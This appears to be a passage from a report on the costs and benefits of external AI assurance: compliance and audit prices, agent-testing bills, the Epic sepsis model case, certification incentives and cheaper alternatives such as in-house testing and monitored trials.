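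The same document estimates that costs would rise by an average of 34% without agreed European standards. This figure seems to come from a survey in which 20% of respondents expected an increase of over 80%, about 13% expected 50% to 80%, and about 27% expected 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. Using 80% for the first group and the midpoints for the other two, the average is 34% only if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises it to about 57%. Neither average is reliable, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 15 responses.

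Preparing for an assessment can cost far more than the assessment itself. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study, estimates in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Only a company without such a system pays the full amount, and it can then use the system for later products. These forecasts were made before the Act became law, so they are rough at best.

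New York bias audits are among the cheapest assessments. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) gives a starting price of about $1,500 to $2,000 for one tool, and low-to-mid five figures for complex work by large firms. This is weak evidence, because Langley works for a company that sells the audits for $1,950 and most of its competitors publish no prices. Still, the low price is plausible because the required calculations are simple.

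Prices for ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certification are harder to find because certifiers usually quote each client separately. BSI's day rate for quality systems is a rough guide to the cost of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which involves similar work. CompliancePoint gives a timetable for AIUC-1 but no price. A vendor should ask for the full-year price, including the quarterly retests.

The best evidence on the cost of bespoke tests comes from the Singapore pilot, where many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours. At BSI's hourly rate of €545, that time would cost about €27,000 to €55,000. The real cost is probably lower, since the deployers' own staff worked some of those hours. This estimate is fairly firm for small tests of chatbots and summarisers but would probably be too low for agents.

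### The cost of running an agent

Computing costs don't seem to have been significant in the pilot, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Agents cost more to test because one task can take dozens of steps, each with at least one call to a model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the June 2026 cost of running three leading models once through each of five benchmarks. The costs ranged from $64 to $2,270.

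Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives the cost per task for many agents on a public leaderboard. From these figures, it's possible to work out the bill for 300 tasks, about the number an agent must complete without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails no more than 1% of the time:

| Benchmark | Median agent, per task | Median agent, 300 tasks | Most expensive agent, 300 tasks |
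|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (TAU-bench) | $0.44 | $130 | $1,100 |
| General assistance (GAIA) | $0.85 | $260 | $5,100 |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | $3.26 | $980 | $9,600 |

These costs come from actual bills, so they are more reliable than most of the figures above, but a commercial agent's tasks may be longer or shorter. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to 0.1% would take ten times as many tasks and could cost almost $100,000 for the most expensive programming agent.

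Some methods can cut these bills, but they suit comparisons better than safety assessments. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, cutting the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The smaller tests still ranked agents in nearly the same order, but they were much worse at predicting each agent's score on the full test. A hospital could use them to choose between two agents, but an assessor shouldn't use them to decide whether one agent meets a 95% pass mark. The smaller tests also omit the tasks that nearly every agent passes, where a failure may be most alarming.

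Shi and colleagues stop an agent's run once a program trained on other agents' runs can confidently predict its outcome. This saved 13% to 26% of the steps and on average changed agents' measured success rates by only one or two percentage points. The method needs past runs on the same tasks, which a custom assessment usually won't have. In one 45-step example, the agent fixed a software bug at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing the fix. Someone running a benchmark can safely skip those last 22 steps, but a safety assessor would want to know whether the agent deleted anything during them.

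### Do outsiders find what insiders miss?

They sometimes do, but there is little public evidence on how often. Clients keep most reports confidential, and the published cases tend to be the striking ones.

The best-known case, from 2021, involves a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, had sold the model to hundreds of American hospitals and health systems. Researchers at Michigan Medicine tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. According to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the model correctly sorted patients by risk 63% of the time, while Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, so the model was much closer to guessing than its customers had reason to expect.

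In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. The researchers thought Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. They also excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, since a warning is of little use to a doctor who is already treating the patient. An outsider who accepted Epic's definition might well have confirmed its figures.

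Epic's case supports independent testing, but perhaps not the usual commercial kind. Michigan Medicine is a health system, so under ISO/IEC's definitions its assessment was closer to second-party than third-party. Epic didn't choose the researchers or set their criteria, and the researchers published the result. A paid assessor with a narrower scope might have missed the problem. One well-known failure also can't show how often outside testing contradicts a vendor's figures.

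Research in other fields gives some general support for external assurance. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of New York's hiring-tool audits, cites work from 1992 to 2015 that found independent audits tend to be better than audits by internal teams or contracted assessors. But its interviews with 16 experts and practitioners show why even a good audit may achieve little. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and the law doesn't require anyone to fix a biased tool. In the worked example, 80% of the loss was avoidable because the vendor would repair the defect, and the saving would be zero if the client ignored the finding.

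### Does certification improve companies or just advertise them?

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that public audits and certificates push companies to improve because failing would damage their reputations. That works only if companies can fail these assessments and customers hear about it when they do.

Market pressure could also make audits worse. NTIA quotes a commenter who thought that market incentives, if they had any effect, would probably encourage lax audits. A company that mainly wants a certificate to show customers has good reason to choose the easiest scheme.

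Even a certificate that changes nothing inside a company can help buyers, as long as good vendors are more likely than bad ones to obtain it. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of vendors are good, and a scheme certifies 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A buyer who picks a certified vendor at random then has about an 88% chance of getting a good one, up from 70%. If the scheme also certified 90% of the bad vendors, the chance would stay at 70%.

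An AI certificate will probably help a vendor more with sales than with finding defects, unless the certification scheme includes demanding tests. A buyer should ask what share of applicants fail.

### Cheaper or better alternatives

| Alternative | When it makes most sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | The company releases often and has skilled testers | Customers may not believe the results |
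| One assessment shared by many buyers | The buyers use almost the same product | It can miss faults in each buyer's own setup |
| A trial with monitoring | Staff can catch mistakes before they do harm | It depends on staff noticing the mistakes |
| A warranty | The loss is financial and easy to measure | It pays after the damage instead of preventing it |
| Not deploying | The benefits are smaller than the remaining risk | The company gives up the benefits |

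*In-house testing* is expensive to set up but gets cheaper with each release. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed officials and suppliers about whether to test in-house or hire outside assessors. British intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there were few outside assessors, and still do most of their assurance themselves. The police had less expertise and outsourced tests of live facial recognition. Some interviewees thought hiring outside assessors would be cheaper than building new facilities, especially in the short term, but Karner and colleagues give no prices to confirm this. They also describe a mixed approach: the government sets the criteria, suppliers test against them and the government checks the result. A large hospital group could similarly set criteria for its chatbot vendors and check their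 test results.

Sharing an assessment can save a lot of money. To use invented figures, if 20 hospitals each spent £40,000 on assessing the same chatbot, the total would be £800,000. One thorough assessment for £60,000, plus a £5,000 check at each hospital, would cost £160,000. Brundage and colleagues expect shared assessments to be especially helpful to organisations with little expertise of their own. But each hospital would rather wait for another to pay. The vendor can solve this by commissioning the report and recovering the cost through its prices, though this gives it influence over the assessor.

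*A trial with monitoring* may be the best value for a product like the hospital's chatbot. Suppose a pharmacist approves every answer before a patient sees it, taking two minutes each at £40 an hour. Checking 5,000 answers would cost about £6,700. The questions would be real, and a fault affecting 0.3% of answers would appear about 15 times. But the pharmacist would have to stay alert, and the method doesn't work for a product that must reply instantly. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* says that monitoring after deployment is the assurance service clients request least, which seems a mistake given how quickly these products change.

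A warranty can be a sensible choice for a tool that predicts stock levels, because money can repair most of the damage, but it is a much weaker choice for medical advice.

The worked example assumed that the vendor would release the chatbot either way, so the decision whether to release it at all needs a separate calculation. Without an assessment, the expected loss is 10% of £2 million, or £200,000. An assessment reduces the expected loss to £104,000 but costs £44,500, including the cost of false alarms, for a total of £148,500. If the vendor expects to earn less than that from the chatbot, it should drop the product, even though the assessment would save more than it costs.

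### How automation is changing the price in 2026

AI systems can now write test questions, play the part of users or attackers, and mark thousands of answers, which makes large tests much cheaper to run. Few firms publish prices, so it is hard to say how far this has lowered clients' bills. Bills may have fallen proportionally less than testing costs, because much of the work in an assessment goes into agreeing on the risks, getting access and calibrating the AI that marks the answers. If running and marking the tests takes 30 hours of a 100-hour engagement, automating 90% of that work saves only 27 hours. Automation may also increase the client's computing bill.

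New York's bias audits can be only partly automated, even though they follow a simple, fixed procedure. Software can quickly calculate an impact ratio, but it can't recover the sex of applicants who didn't state it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that two employees of the audit firm Eticas built to carry out the legally required tests. They still ran into problems with the data, the choice of groups to include and the metrics.

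Automation also improves in-house testing, which reduces what an outside assessor adds. Suppose automated tools let the vendor in the worked example catch 75% of the defects that the assessor would find. The expected saving from the outside assessment falls to £24,000, well below its £44,500 cost. If automation also halved the £40,000 in fees and staff time, the vendor would lose only £500 by buying the assessment. As good testing tools become widely available, outside assessors will probably earn more of their fee from their credibility and from questioning the vendor's definitions, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's.

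An automated tester can share the product's blind spots, so a client should ask which models the assessor uses and how often people check the models' work. A cheap test with 100,000 questions could easily be worse value than 300 questions that an experienced pharmacist helped to write.

### When to pay for it

Outside assurance is most worth paying for when a failure would be expensive or hard to reverse, the company's own testers lack the skills to find it, and someone has the authority to delay the release. It also makes sense when a good report would win over customers who can't test the product themselves. A vendor that sells one stable product to many hospitals can spread the cost of an assessment across its sales. A hospital that is about to remove human checks from a medical tool has a strong reason to pay for an assessment first.

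The case for external assurance is much weaker for a product that changes every week, unless the price includes retests. It is also weak if the client won't give the assessor enough access, or has already decided to launch whatever the report says. A company with a small budget and no tests of its own should usually start with in-house tests and a monitored trial, then pay an outsider to look for what those missed. If a company is buying assurance only because a customer wants a certificate, it should find out which certificate the customer will accept and treat the fee as a sales cost.

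Testing explanations is worth the extra money when people will act on the reasons. A borrower given the wrong reason for a refusal may spend years fixing the wrong problem, and a doctor may overrule a correct warning because the stated reason looks absurd. Lenders in the United States also have a legal duty to give accurate reasons. Testing is also worthwhile when a model could be right for a reason that makes it useless. For instance, a sepsis model might rely on whether a doctor has already ordered a blood test for infection. It would look accurate on past records but mostly flag patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. Even in these cases, the tests can support only limited claims about the explanations, so the client should decide in advance which claim it needs.

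Testing outcomes alone is enough when the results appear quickly, mistakes are easy to correct and nobody relies on the system's reasons. For example, if a model predicts how many boxes of gloves a hospital's wards will use next week, the hospital can check the prediction by counting the boxes used.
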